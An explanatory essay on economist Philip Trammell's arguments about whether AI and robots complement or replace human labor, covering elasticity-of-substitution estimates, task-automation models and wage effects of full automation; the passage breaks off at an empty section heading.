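# Philip Trammell on whether AI substitutes for or complements human labor

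## What substitution means, and why Trammell thinks capital and labor have been complements so far

A firm that can make its product with more machines and fewer workers can substitute capital for labor. How easily a whole economy can do this affects how its income is divided between workers and owners of capital, and whether output can keep growing when the number of machines grows but the number of workers doesn't. The question about AI and robots is whether they will still need workers to be useful, as earlier machines did, or will replace them.

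Philip Trammell, an economist with a doctorate from Oxford, is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, and a research scholar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Since 2020 he has written and spoken about what would happen to growth, wages and the division of income if machines could do essentially all human work:

- October 2020: Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey the economic models of AI for readers from outside economics as well as inside it. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia.
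- May 2021: Trammell discusses the survey in a podcast, Hear This Idea's *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021).
- October 2023: Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, recast the survey for economists. They revised it in September 2025 and Trammell and Korinek published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.
- 7 February 2025: Trammell posts "The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages" on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a companion piece, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*.
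- October 2025: Trammell talks with Anson Ho of Epoch AI about what economic theory can and cannot tell us about advanced AI.
- December 2025: Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that advanced AI will make capital a true substitute for labor. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster. They added several notes in January 2026.
- 27 March 2026: Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, asks whether a preference for human work could keep labor's share of income high.
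- June 2026: Patel interviews Trammell together with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago.

### Measuring substitution

Capital means everything productive other than labor, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory's equipment, a computer, or a robot. The labor share is the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages. Nearly all the rest goes to the owners of capital and is called the capital share.

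In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it adds. When capital grows more plentiful, its owners have more to rent out, but each unit earns less. The elasticity of substitution, ε, determines which effect is larger, and so whether the owners' share of income rises or falls. If the cost of capital falls by 1% relative to wages, firms raise capital per worker by ε percent. Equivalently, if capital per worker rises by 1%, capital's relative price has to fall by 1/ε percent before firms will use all of it.

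When ε is below one, an input that becomes more plentiful loses income share, because its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises. Economists call such inputs gross complements. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took a larger part of people's income when it was scarce than it does now. When ε is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes and the plentiful one gains share, as factory goods did against handmade ones after the Industrial Revolution. The extreme cases are left and right shoes, which have an elasticity of zero, and perfect substitutes, where a fixed amount of one input can always replace a unit of the other. Economists add the word "gross" because even these substitutes can make each other slightly more productive, as an extra machine may do for a worker when ε is 2.

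Most of the models in this debate use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which keeps ε the same however much capital and labor there is:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. A is capital-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as more capital, and B is labor-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as more workers. If ε equals one, ρ is zero and the formula takes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which each input's share of income is constant.

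In the CES function, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is (AK/BL)^ρ. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and labor 60%. If capital then doubles relative to labor and technology doesn't change, the ratio of their incomes changes by a factor of 2^ρ.

| ε | ρ | Capital's price relative to wages | Capital share after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | falls to 25% of its old level | 25% |
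| 1 | 0 | falls to 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | falls to about 71% | about 48.5% |

After ten doublings, capital would earn less than 0.1% of income if ε were 0.5 and more than 95% if it were 2.

The same threshold determines whether adding capital alone can raise output without limit. If ε = 0.5 and effective capital (AK) and effective labor (BL) both equal 100, output is 50. Multiplying effective capital by ten raises output to about 91, but no amount of additional capital can raise it above 100, because labor becomes the bottleneck. Going higher requires more workers or technology that increases the effective labor each worker supplies. With an elasticity above one, there is no such ceiling.

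### Baumol, Jevons and Piketty

Trammell and Patel name the two cases after economists. They call gross complements "Baumol," after William Baumol, who studied why spending shifts toward activities such as live entertainment, where productivity grows slowly. If AI makes most things cheap but some important goods still require workers, spending moves to those goods and the labor share could even rise. They call gross substitutes "Jevons," after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In this case, robots stay useful however many there are, so their owners' share of income rises toward 100%.

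They illustrate the Baumol case with a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new well earns more. But if every owner digs until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, and the owners as a group end up poorer.

The French economist Thomas Piketty assumes the opposite in his account of inequality. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), he argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to widen from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Trammell and Patel accept that wealth tends to concentrate. But concentrated ownership of an asset creates much income inequality only if the asset earns a large share of all income. Two private firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, for example, with little effect on income inequality. Piketty's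 argument therefore requires the capital share to hold steady or rise as the rich accumulate capital, which requires an elasticity above one. He thinks the elasticity has been above one for centuries.

His evidence, as Trammell and Patel report it, comes from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. Capital's share of income also dipped in those years, whereas scarcity should have raised it if capital and labor were gross complements.

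Trammell and Patel offer several possible explanations for the dip. Governments regulated capital unusually tightly in those decades. Consumers may have shifted their spending between industries that use more capital and industries that use less. After the wars there may have been unused opportunities for new machines, so that the first doubling of the capital stock hardly lowered its returns, although later doublings would have. If this last explanation is right, the elasticity was above one, as Piketty argues, but only over a limited range, so it could not last.

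The economist Matthew Rognlie's 2014 reworking of the figures is harder to reconcile with Piketty's argument. Once Rognlie allows for depreciation and changing prices and leaves out housing, the capital stock and the capital share move in opposite directions, as they should in the Baumol case. Leaving out housing makes sense for studying how machines and workers combine, but less clearly for measuring how much income goes to owners, since rent is income too.

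Recent US data also gives Piketty some support. Trammell and Patel say the capital share in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40%, and they concede that it has lately reached as much as 44% in the US nonfarm business sector, though the share for the whole economy is lower and flatter. But Imas told Patel that changes in accounting may explain the rise, and cited work that finds no fall in the labor share when the accounting method is held constant.

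### The case for complements

Trammell and Patel are interested in the future, but they argue about the past because they think that the more wrong Piketty was about it, the more will change once his assumption comes true. They offer several kinds of evidence against him, some stronger than others.

They begin by noting that capital's share of income has long been stable. If people need both capital and labor, spending on each will grow in step, as spending on left and right shoes does. On Piketty's view, the stability is a coincidence. The stable share is at best suggestive evidence that capital and labor are complements, because an elasticity of substitution of exactly one would also keep it constant, whatever happened to technology. With an elasticity below one, the share stays constant only if labor-augmenting technology makes effective labor grow as fast as capital.

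Trammell and Patel's argument from the direction of invention gives a reason to expect that it would. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labor, which makes sense if labor is the bottleneck. If it were not, inventors would do better to improve whatever is most plentiful. For an owner of a thousand robots who also employs a hundred equivalent workers, a 1% improvement in the robots is worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in the workers. The reasoning comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Trammell and Korinek use it too. However, nobody observes A and B directly. Economists infer them from prices and quantities using an assumption about ε, so the direction of invention is not fully independent evidence about ε.

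If capital could already do without labor, reinvestment alone could sustain growth, with robot factories building more robot factories, and each improvement in the machines could permanently raise the growth rate. But frontier economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. That steadiness is also strong evidence against very easy substitution, but weaker evidence against an elasticity moderately above one. In the CES function, capital's share of income equals (AK/Y)^ρ, so if ε = 2 and that share is 40%, today's machines without workers would produce 0.4², or 16%, of today's output. If the capital stock is worth two to three years of output, the machines would produce 5 to 8% of their own value each year. Capital has traditionally worn out at 5 to 10% a year, so this output could barely replace the worn-out machines and could not drive growth. In January 2026 Trammell added a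 caveat. He suspects that the steady arrival of new goods might slow or even block the acceleration that standard theory predicts, though he thinks a permanent block is unlikely.

The argument therefore depends mostly on direct estimates of the elasticity. Trammell and Patel cite work by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who find at the firm and industry level that the return on capital falls quickly as capital grows, and by Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul, who find that among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. They also cite a review of the American literature, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, in which Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) analyze why 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 differ. They estimate a long-run elasticity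 for the whole economy of between 0.45 and 0.87, and reject an elasticity of one throughout. Most of their estimates for single industries do not differ significantly from the figure for the whole economy.

A wider review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), arrives at a lower number still. The 3,186 estimates it collected from 121 studies average 0.9, close enough to one to make Cobb-Douglas look like a fair approximation. Gechert and colleagues then checked for publication bias. An estimate's size should be unrelated to its imprecision, but if researchers and journals prefer statistically significant positive results, an imprecise study gets published only when its estimate happens to be large. They found this pattern, and correcting for it lowers the average to 0.5.

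They then gave more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and to those that use data on firms' demand for both capital and labor. That brings their estimate to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. They admit that any definition of best practice is subjective. In the example above, where capital starts with 40% of income and then doubles relative to labor, its share would fall to 38% with their raw average, 25% after the correction for bias, and about 12% with their preferred estimate.

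Both reviews give ranges for the elasticity that lie below one, but they disagree about why estimates vary between studies. Knoblach and colleagues trace most of the variation to how researchers model technological change, while Gechert and colleagues find that such assumptions make little systematic difference. Gechert and colleagues also distrust comparisons between countries, the kind of evidence that Bentolila and Saint-Paul supply. But they find that such comparisons tend to raise the estimated elasticity, so this flaw would, if anything, favor Piketty.

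If the elasticity is below one, accumulating capital raises the labor share, which also rules out Piketty's explanation for any recent fall in that share. Gechert and colleagues list other explanations that do not require a high elasticity, including automation, offshoring, the growing dominance of large firms and an aging population.

Trammell's wording has varied accordingly. In the 2020 survey, he and Korinek described the estimates of ρ as substantially negative, which puts ε well below one. In the September 2025 revision, citing a later version of the Gechert review, they call labor and capital "at least weakly gross complements", which means only that ε is no greater than one. This weaker claim is easier to defend and still contradicts Piketty's.

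In June 2026 Trammell gave Patel a more concrete reason to think that labor remains a bottleneck. Imas had remarked that machines already make some things without human help. Trammell replied that this is true only of the final step, and that workers are still involved further back in the supply chain, where the machines themselves are made. For American computers and electronics, capital's share of the value added along the whole chain has stayed at around 50%. He also offered a gloomy reading of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it. Patel countered that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though far more computing power exists. If that continued, computing would behave more like the Jevons case.

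### Estimates for AI capital

The studies in both reviews date from before the current generation of AI. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, have tried to estimate the elasticity for AI itself. They are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and they build their production function in layers. High-skill workers, meaning those with a college degree, combine with equipment. AI capital combines with that pair, and the resulting bundle combines with low-skill workers. Each layer has its own elasticity:

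- 0.24 between high-skill workers and equipment, which makes them strong complements
- 0.89 between AI capital and the pair of high-skill workers and equipment
- about 2.7 between the whole bundle and low-skill workers

So AI appears as a mild complement to college-educated workers and their equipment. The 2.7 measures how well the whole bundle, including graduates, replaces low-skill workers. It does not measure how well AI alone replaces them, because the version of the model that Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate contains no direct link between AI and low-skill workers.

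The estimate of 0.89 stayed below one every time Luduvice and Pinheiro re-estimated the model on resampled data, but it is less certain what the figure measures. Their series for AI chips is short, with a quality-adjusted stock of $15 billion in 2018 and $625 billion in 2024, so they estimate the model with computers and peripherals as a stand-in, and the conditions specific to AI apply only from 2013 onward. AI's weight within the high-skill bundle is about 2.4%. The result therefore mostly describes how businesses used computing hardware while AI was a very small part of production.

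Each of these estimates reflects only the machines that firms had when economists collected the data, and the range of prices and quantities that occurred. No firm in any of the samples could buy a machine able to do everything its workers did, so the samples don't show what firms would do with one. The 2020 survey already acknowledged that the elasticity might differ when capital is much more abundant than labor, or might change over time for other reasons.

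Trammell can therefore accept low estimates of the past elasticity of substitution between capital and labor and still expect capital to replace labor. In his February 2025 post, he wrote that the two are gross complements at present because full automation has not happened, so a factory with hardly anyone left to operate it produces very little. In March 2026 he called labor's necessity by far the main reason its share of income has stayed high, and treated a taste for human work as a separate matter for the future. On this view, the elasticity depends on what machines can do and can change as they take over more tasks.

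## How automating more tasks first helps workers and then removes the need for them

Production consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution can change as machines learn to do more of them. Trammell and Korinek show how in the September 2025 version of their survey, using a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Automation in this model raises wages at first, but if it continues far enough, it leaves workers with almost none of the economy's income.

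### When some tasks still need people

Output depends on a large number of equally important tasks. The tasks are gross complements, so doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another. People can do all of the tasks, and machines can do a fraction b of them. On that fraction, one unit of capital accomplishes as much as one unit of labor.

If machines are plentiful enough, firms use them for every task they can do and keep the workers for the others. Each automatable task then gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1−b) units of labor. Output is

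Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the CES function again, with A = b^((1−ρ)/ρ) and B = (1−b)^((1−ρ)/ρ). Because the tasks are complements, ρ is negative, so B rises and A falls as b increases. Automation therefore works like extra labor combined with a loss of capital, rather than like extra capital, as one might expect. When machines take over a task, the workers who used to do it move to the tasks that still need people, which are the ones that limit output. The machines cover more tasks and do a bit less of each, but this lowers output only slightly while machines are abundant.

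Suppose ρ = −1, so the elasticity is 0.5, and the economy has 10 units of capital and 1 unit of labor. Capital and labor stay fixed while b rises.

| Share of tasks automated (b) | Effective capital (AK) | Effective labor (BL) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 17.8 | 16 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 12.3 | 100 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10/11 | 12.1 | 121 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

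The wage peaks at about 4.7, when machines can do 70% of tasks. Further automation crowds workers into so few tasks that those tasks stop being the bottleneck. Effective labor overtakes effective capital when machines can do about 76% of tasks. Since the two are still gross complements, labor then loses income share because it is the more plentiful input, as capital did when it was more plentiful.

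At b = 10/11, K/b and L/(1−b) both equal 11, and one more machine adds as much output as one more worker. If b rises further, there isn't enough capital to do all the automatable tasks at that level of output, so people do some of them. Capital and labor have become perfect substitutes at the margin. The wage is 1, which is also what a worker would earn in this economy if machines could do nothing.

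An economist who measured the elasticity by varying capital while holding b fixed would get 0.5 at every point before the threshold. Economists therefore can't tell from low past estimates how close an economy is to the threshold.

The fall in wages depends on holding capital fixed. If the economy had 100 units of capital instead of 10, automating 90% of tasks would give a wage of about 30 and a labor share of 55%. The outcome depends on whether automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and people save enough for capital to keep up, output per person can grow steadily while labor's share settles at a positive level. In the October 2023 version of their paper, Trammell and Korinek note that this may be what labor-augmenting progress has consisted of for centuries. If so, AI that automates more tasks but never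 all of them would continue that trend.

### When no task needs people

The last few tasks make little difference while capital is scarce. In the example, going from b = 10/11 to full automation doesn't change output, the wage or the labor share at all if capital stays at 10. The difference appears once capital accumulates:

| Capital | Labor share if one task in eleven needs people | Labor share if no task does |
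|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.1% |

If one task in eleven still needs people, labor becomes the bottleneck again, its share heads back toward 100%, and output can never exceed 121. If no task needs people, output is K + L and has no upper limit.

Trammell and Korinek write the general case as Y = AK + BL. Labor's share is BL/(AK + BL), which goes to zero because the economy can use its output to make more machines but not more people. Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never improves, reinvestment makes output grow exponentially. On the Hear This Idea podcast in 2021, Trammell guessed that growth might be around 20% a year, though he asked the hosts not to quote him.

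Growth would then accelerate, because inventors would turn from saving labor to improving machines, which raises A and therefore the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value present and future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop this acceleration, even if people save less as they get richer. Scarce land and minerals wouldn't protect labor's share either. If natural resources keep earning 5% of income, slightly more than they earn today, capital ends up with the other 95%.

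The labor share would fall to zero in the long run even with imperfect substitution, as long as the elasticity stayed above one. But the share would approach zero gradually, and the model doesn't specify how long this would take. By comparison, in the most extreme scenario that Korinek published with the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, labor's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

### Why full automation would eventually pay

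Trammell and Korinek argue that if it is possible to build machines that do all human work, however expensive they are, economic growth will eventually make them worth building. Most forecasts of full automation assume that machines will become much more capable for their price, but this argument doesn't require that.

Trammell explained the idea in the podcast with a robot that can do everything a person can but costs a billion dollars. Nobody would build it today, but wages rise with ordinary growth of about 2% a year until hiring a person costs more than running the robot. From then on, growth depends only on accumulating capital. The reasoning goes back to a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's version, computers keep getting cheaper, and growth jumps from 4.3% a year to 45% once robots become cheap enough to replace workers.

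In the model that Trammell and Korinek base on this idea, capital can serve either as equipment, which workers use, or as robots, which replace them. Robots become worth building once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1−α)

where θ is the number of workers that a unit of capital can replace when used as a robot, so that 1/θ is the price of a robot that replaces one worker, and α is the share of income that equipment earns. As equipment piles up, it makes each worker more valuable, and at some point converting a little equipment into robots adds more than it costs.

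If α is one third, robots become worth buying once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Suppose capital per worker starts at $250,000 and grows by 2% a year. A robot costing $1 million would become worth buying after 35 years, and the billion-dollar robot after about 380. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that robots will be worth buying eventually, but little reason to expect it soon. Progress in AI matters mostly because it can lower the price of robots. The price could fall much faster if machines did the research that improves them.

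Several economists, including Korinek, hope that governments and companies can steer technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. Trammell and Korinek think it will be difficult to do this forever while keeping the economy growing, because growth raises wages and so strengthens the incentive to automate. In the example above, a tax that doubled the price of robots would delay their arrival by 35 years. A tax that kept rising with wages could hold them off indefinitely, but the country would give up more and more output. Their argument still leaves room for steering that delays automation by several decades, which would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it.

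### The objection that new tasks will keep appearing

The argument so far assumes a fixed list of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo emphasize that technology has created new tasks while automating old ones, and David Autor and colleagues have documented that new kinds of work, from web development to data science, partly made up for the work that machines took over. If people keep inventing tasks that only people can do, b may never reach one.

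Trammell and Korinek accept part of this. They warn that extrapolating from how quickly machines are taking over the tasks in today's job databases may make full automation seem much closer than it is, because those databases leave out tasks that don't exist yet. They also suggest that the novelty of new tasks is partly superficial, since most modern white-collar jobs could be described as specialized versions of a scribe's or philosopher's job.

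Their main reply is that humans have a finite set of mental and physical capabilities. Every new task a person can do draws on those capabilities, so machines that replicate all of them can do the new tasks too. New tasks can then keep appearing without creating any need for workers.

If the reply is right, new tasks protect workers only while machines lack some capability that the tasks require. That could still be a long time, because a single missing capability may keep people necessary, as the one task in eleven does in the example. The reply doesn't cover work that customers want a person to do even though a machine could.

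### Machines that build machines

The billion-dollar robot's price stays fixed while wages rise, but if people are needed to build robots, higher wages make robots more expensive too. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray have studied this case, and Trammell and Korinek summarize a simplified version of their model in the October 2023 survey.

In Mookherjee and Ray's model, robots can fully replace people in making final goods but are worse than people at making robots. If making robots continues to depend on human labor, robots raise the limit on output but don't remove it, and labor's share of income eventually approaches 100% because human labor is the scarce input to making robots. Labor's share falls to zero only if robots are good enough at making robots that, with plenty of capital, one robot's work produces more than one new robot. Mookherjee and Ray call this the von Neumann singularity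 condition, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-replicating machines.

People could also remain necessary at the other end of the supply chain. Suppose machines build machines without help, but making consumer goods still takes both capital and labor. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, workers receive a constant share of consumer spending. For example, if capital earned 40% of that spending and workers earned 60%, growth of 20% a year in the capital stock would raise consumption by 8% a year, and the workers' share would stay at 60%.

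Trammell and Korinek compare this to recent decades, in which manufacturing has come to use more capital while demand for workers in consumer services has stayed high. They then set the case aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly one in consumer goods. Above one, labor's share falls to zero, and below one, a shortage of labor holds back consumption. But the elasticity has to be exactly one only if consumption is to grow rapidly while labor's share stays constant. If it is below one, workers can still keep a large share of income, no matter how many machines are built by other machines.

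### How the survey's claims became stronger

Trammell and Korinek have become more definite about where this leads. In the February 2023 text of their 2020 survey, they said they were surveying possibilities instead of predicting the future. They wrote that wages might fall, rise more slowly than output, keep pace with it or outgrow it, so labor's share could rise or fall.

In the 2021 podcast, Trammell said the outcome depends on whether labor remains a bottleneck. If it does, workers keep most of the income. If growth takes off, he said, labor's share of income falls to zero or close to it in nearly all the models, even where wages rise a lot.

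By October 2023, Trammell and Korinek had concluded that the literature as a whole suggests sufficiently advanced AI is likely to both speed up growth and lower the labor share. In September 2025, they called these effects robust when production is fully automated, and wrote that an economy with both "will likely prevail at some point in the future".

Both later versions also state that they offer no probabilities for particular scenarios. Most of the stronger language is consistent with this, since it describes what would happen if machines could replace workers. But the 2025 sentence predicts that machines will replace them. That prediction depends on the argument that full automation eventually becomes profitable, which assumes that such machines are possible and that their price doesn't rise along with wages.

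### Whether the switch has begun

In a 2021 paper, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching rapid growth driven by automation:

- capital and labor becoming gross substitutes
- faster productivity growth
- a rising capital share
- a rising ratio of capital to output
- information technology making up more of the capital stock
- more productivity growth that standard accounts miss

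He concluded that such a period was not near. In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported that one of them had extended the analysis to 2025, in work still in progress, and reached the same conclusion. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little sign that machines were starting to drive growth by building more machines.

Trammell is now on the team behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators. The team kept three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, the capital share and the information technology share. It dropped the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret, and it dropped unrecorded productivity growth for similar reasons. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. When output is roughly AK, the ratio is about 1/A, which falls as machines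 improve.

As of 1 July 2026, the team rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation, two as strong evidence and none as decisive. Growth in output and productivity was neutral. The two strong ratings went to the capital share and to the share of software and research in business assets. The team compares each indicator with the range it would probably have occupied if its trend had gone flat in 2010. An indicator that keeps climbing at the same pace as before can therefore count as strong evidence, as both of these do.

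Trammell discussed how to measure self-replicating capital in a March 2026 interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The tracker measures capital's share of income along a product's whole supply chain, the same measure he later cited to Patel. Suppose a factory without workers buys parts for 60 cents and adds 40 cents of value to make a one-dollar product. If half the income from making the parts goes to workers, capital receives 30 cents from the parts and all 40 cents from the factory. Its share is then 100% in the factory but 70% along the chain. A share of 100% along the chain would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without people, much as Mookherjee and Ray's condition requires. For electronics the measure is flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry is below its peak earlier this century. The team plans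 to describe its methods in a working paper.

These figures are good evidence that no major industry has removed people from its supply chain, but weaker evidence about how much machines can do. In the worked example, capital earns only 9% of income when machines do half of all tasks, and steady automation can leave its share unchanged for a long time. Trammell and Korinek add that if automated research sets off the change, economic data may give almost no advance notice. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in that simulation becomes explosive within six years.

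## Why wages could rise even as labor's share of income vanishes

Total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share, so wages can rise while the share falls if output grows fast enough. If labor's share fell from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, workers would earn twice as much in total. In the task model, the early stages of automation also raise wages while lowering labor's share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that real economies are now at this stage, so further automation would lower labor's share and raise average wages, though wages could still fall in some sectors.

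In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) asks what happens to wages once machines can produce everything people consume for less than human work costs today. Output would be much higher and labor's share much lower, but Trammell argues that we can't tell from theory alone which change is larger. He assumes that workers earn their marginal product, that capital becomes abundant, and that labor-augmenting technology (B) stops improving, so that any change in wages comes from automation.

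He takes no side, which fits his general view of economic theory. He told Epoch AI in October 2025 that theory is "primarily a destructive project", most useful for showing that things people take for granted don't have to be true.

### Three economies with the same machines

Trammell's answer depends on how well machines replace workers and on returns to scale, meaning whether doubling both capital and labor doubles output. The examples below use his production functions, with B and L fixed at 1 and effective capital (AK) rising from 100 to 10,000.

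| Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| (√AK + √BL)² | rises from 11 to 101 | falls from 9% to 1% |
| AK + BL | stays at 1 | falls from 1% to 0.01% |
| √(AK + BL) | falls from about 0.05 to 0.005 | falls from 0.5% to 0.005% |

In the top row, the elasticity of substitution is 2, so machines can produce without workers but still make workers somewhat more productive. Output grows 84-fold and labor's share falls to about a ninth of its old level, so the wage rises about ninefold. In the middle row, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and an extra machine neither helps nor hurts a worker. In the bottom row, they are also perfect substitutes, but returns to scale are decreasing, so as the economy gets crowded, each additional worker or machine adds less to output.

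Trammell summarizes the possible effects of full automation on wages like this:

| Returns to scale | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | uncertain | wages fall |
| Constant | wages rise | uncertain |
| Increasing | wages rise | wages rise |

If production has constant returns to scale and machines are perfect substitutes for labor, the wage equals B however many machines there are, though B could be higher or lower than today's wage.

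Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough capital for the larger population. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain, although those who do the work immigrants are best at may lose. More generally, with constant returns and only two inputs, extra capital can't lower the wage. It may lower the return on existing capital, but the income its owners lose then goes to workers.

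### The kilowatt-hour argument

Trammell describes two opposite mistakes. One comes from people without a background in economics, who often ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. But a kilowatt-hour could then produce a lot of valuable goods, so power plant owners could charge a high price for it. Their argument works only with decreasing returns to scale, which people usually don't mention.

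Trammell suspects that the intuition that wages would fall comes from looking at one industry at a time. If cheap robots enter a single line of work and nothing else changes, the price of its output falls, and so do its wages. When the whole economy expands together, wages fall only if something else, such as land, can't expand with it.

People would also keep using equipment. In the model from the previous section where capital can serve as either equipment or robots, the wage after automation depends on the price of a robot. If equipment earns a third of income, each person and each robot ends up with equipment worth half the price of a robot. So the more expensive robots are, the more equipment each worker has and the higher the wage. If the price of a robot falls to an eighth of its previous level, the wage halves. General productivity growth can make up for this, but only if robots improve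 less than three times as fast as general productivity.

### How low the wage would be

With constant returns and perfect substitutes, the open question is how large B is. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) conclude that wages would end up low. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. They use a version of the task model and choose its parameters so that labor starts with 66% of income. In one simulation, automating every task takes 20 years, and wages rise slightly before they collapse. In another, it takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. Their parameters imply that the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.5, while output then grows by 18% a year.

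Trammell calls this calculation misguided, because today's data can't determine the final wage. The revised survey explains the problem with a slightly more general production function:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + a₁(a₂BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a₁ is the weight of labor in production and a₂ is an extra term for worker productivity. If a₂ = a₁^(−1/ρ), the two terms cancel, and the function fits today's data equally well whatever a₁ is. But under full automation ρ becomes 1 and the wage becomes a₁a₂B, which does depend on a₁. If ρ is −1 today, setting a₁ to 10 makes a₂ 10 too, and the final wage is 100 times what it would be if both were 1. In Korinek and Suh's example, an a₁ of about 1.7 would be enough to leave the wage where it started.

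Trammell reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that nothing in particular justified the original choice, and the two repeat the objection in their September 2025 revision. They still think the finding that automation raises wages at first is robust, and that the possibility that it might lower them later is important.

The objection doesn't show that wages would be high, since an a₁ below 1 would make the final wage even lower than Korinek and Suh's. A better estimate would need information about the machines. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace a person's work, or what that computing power could earn in its best other use. Nobody can measure this well until machines can do whole jobs.

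### Moving capital away from workers

The other mistake, which Trammell sees more often among people with economics backgrounds, is to conclude that more or better capital can't lower wages if returns are constant and machines complement workers at least slightly. That would be true if capital were all of one kind, but capital has several uses, and its owners can move it away from the ones that help workers.

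He illustrates this with an economy that can produce goods with robots alone or with workers and equipment:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α(BL)^(1−α)

A is now the efficiency of robots, and z is the fraction of capital used as equipment. Owners move capital between the two uses until both earn the same return:

A = α(zK)^(α−1)(BL)^(1−α)

Solving for the amount of equipment gives zK = (α/A)^(1/(1−α)) × BL. Better robots reduce this amount, because only the most useful tools can still earn as much as a robot does. The wage is the marginal product of labor:

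w = (1 − α) × (α/A)^(α/(1−α)) × B

If α is one third and robots become four times as efficient, workers keep only an eighth of their equipment and the wage halves. Doubling the number of robots doesn't change the wage in this model, because K doesn't appear in the formula.

For wages to rise, labor-augmenting technology has to grow faster than α/(1−α) times the growth rate of robot efficiency. With α at one third, it has to grow more than half as fast as robot efficiency. Labor-augmenting technology has historically grown by about 2% a year, so at that rate wages would rise only if robots improved by less than 4% a year. That condition may be hard to meet if inventors turn to improving machines, as Trammell and Korinek expect.

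This condition comes from the revised survey and corrects a slip in the February post. Trammell wrote there that if A and B grow at the same rate, the amount of equipment stays constant and wages rise. His equation implies that the equipment shrinks, and that wages rise only if α is below one half. Since economists usually put α at around one third, his conclusion about wages still holds.

The model assumes that buyers treat goods made by robots alone as interchangeable with goods made by workers. If they didn't, workers' goods would become more expensive as equipment moved away from workers, and wages would fall by less.

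### Workers who can't change occupation

An increase in average wages could also leave most workers behind. Trammell considers an economy with two groups of workers who can't switch places. Machines are imperfect substitutes for one group and perfect substitutes for the other:

Y = (√AK + √(B₁L₁))² + B₂L₂

Suppose one worker in twenty belongs to the first group, and B₁ and B₂ are both 1. When effective capital rises from 100 to 10,000, the average wage rises about sevenfold, but 19 out of 20 workers earn what they did before. Trammell warns that full automation could even lower almost everyone's wages in such an economy.

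Workers can move to the occupations where pay is rising only if they can acquire the skills those occupations require. Trammell and Korinek say automation can also make wages more equal, depending on whose work machines replace. So far AI has narrowed productivity differences in customer service, writing and some other fields, but widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

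### Land and other fixed resources

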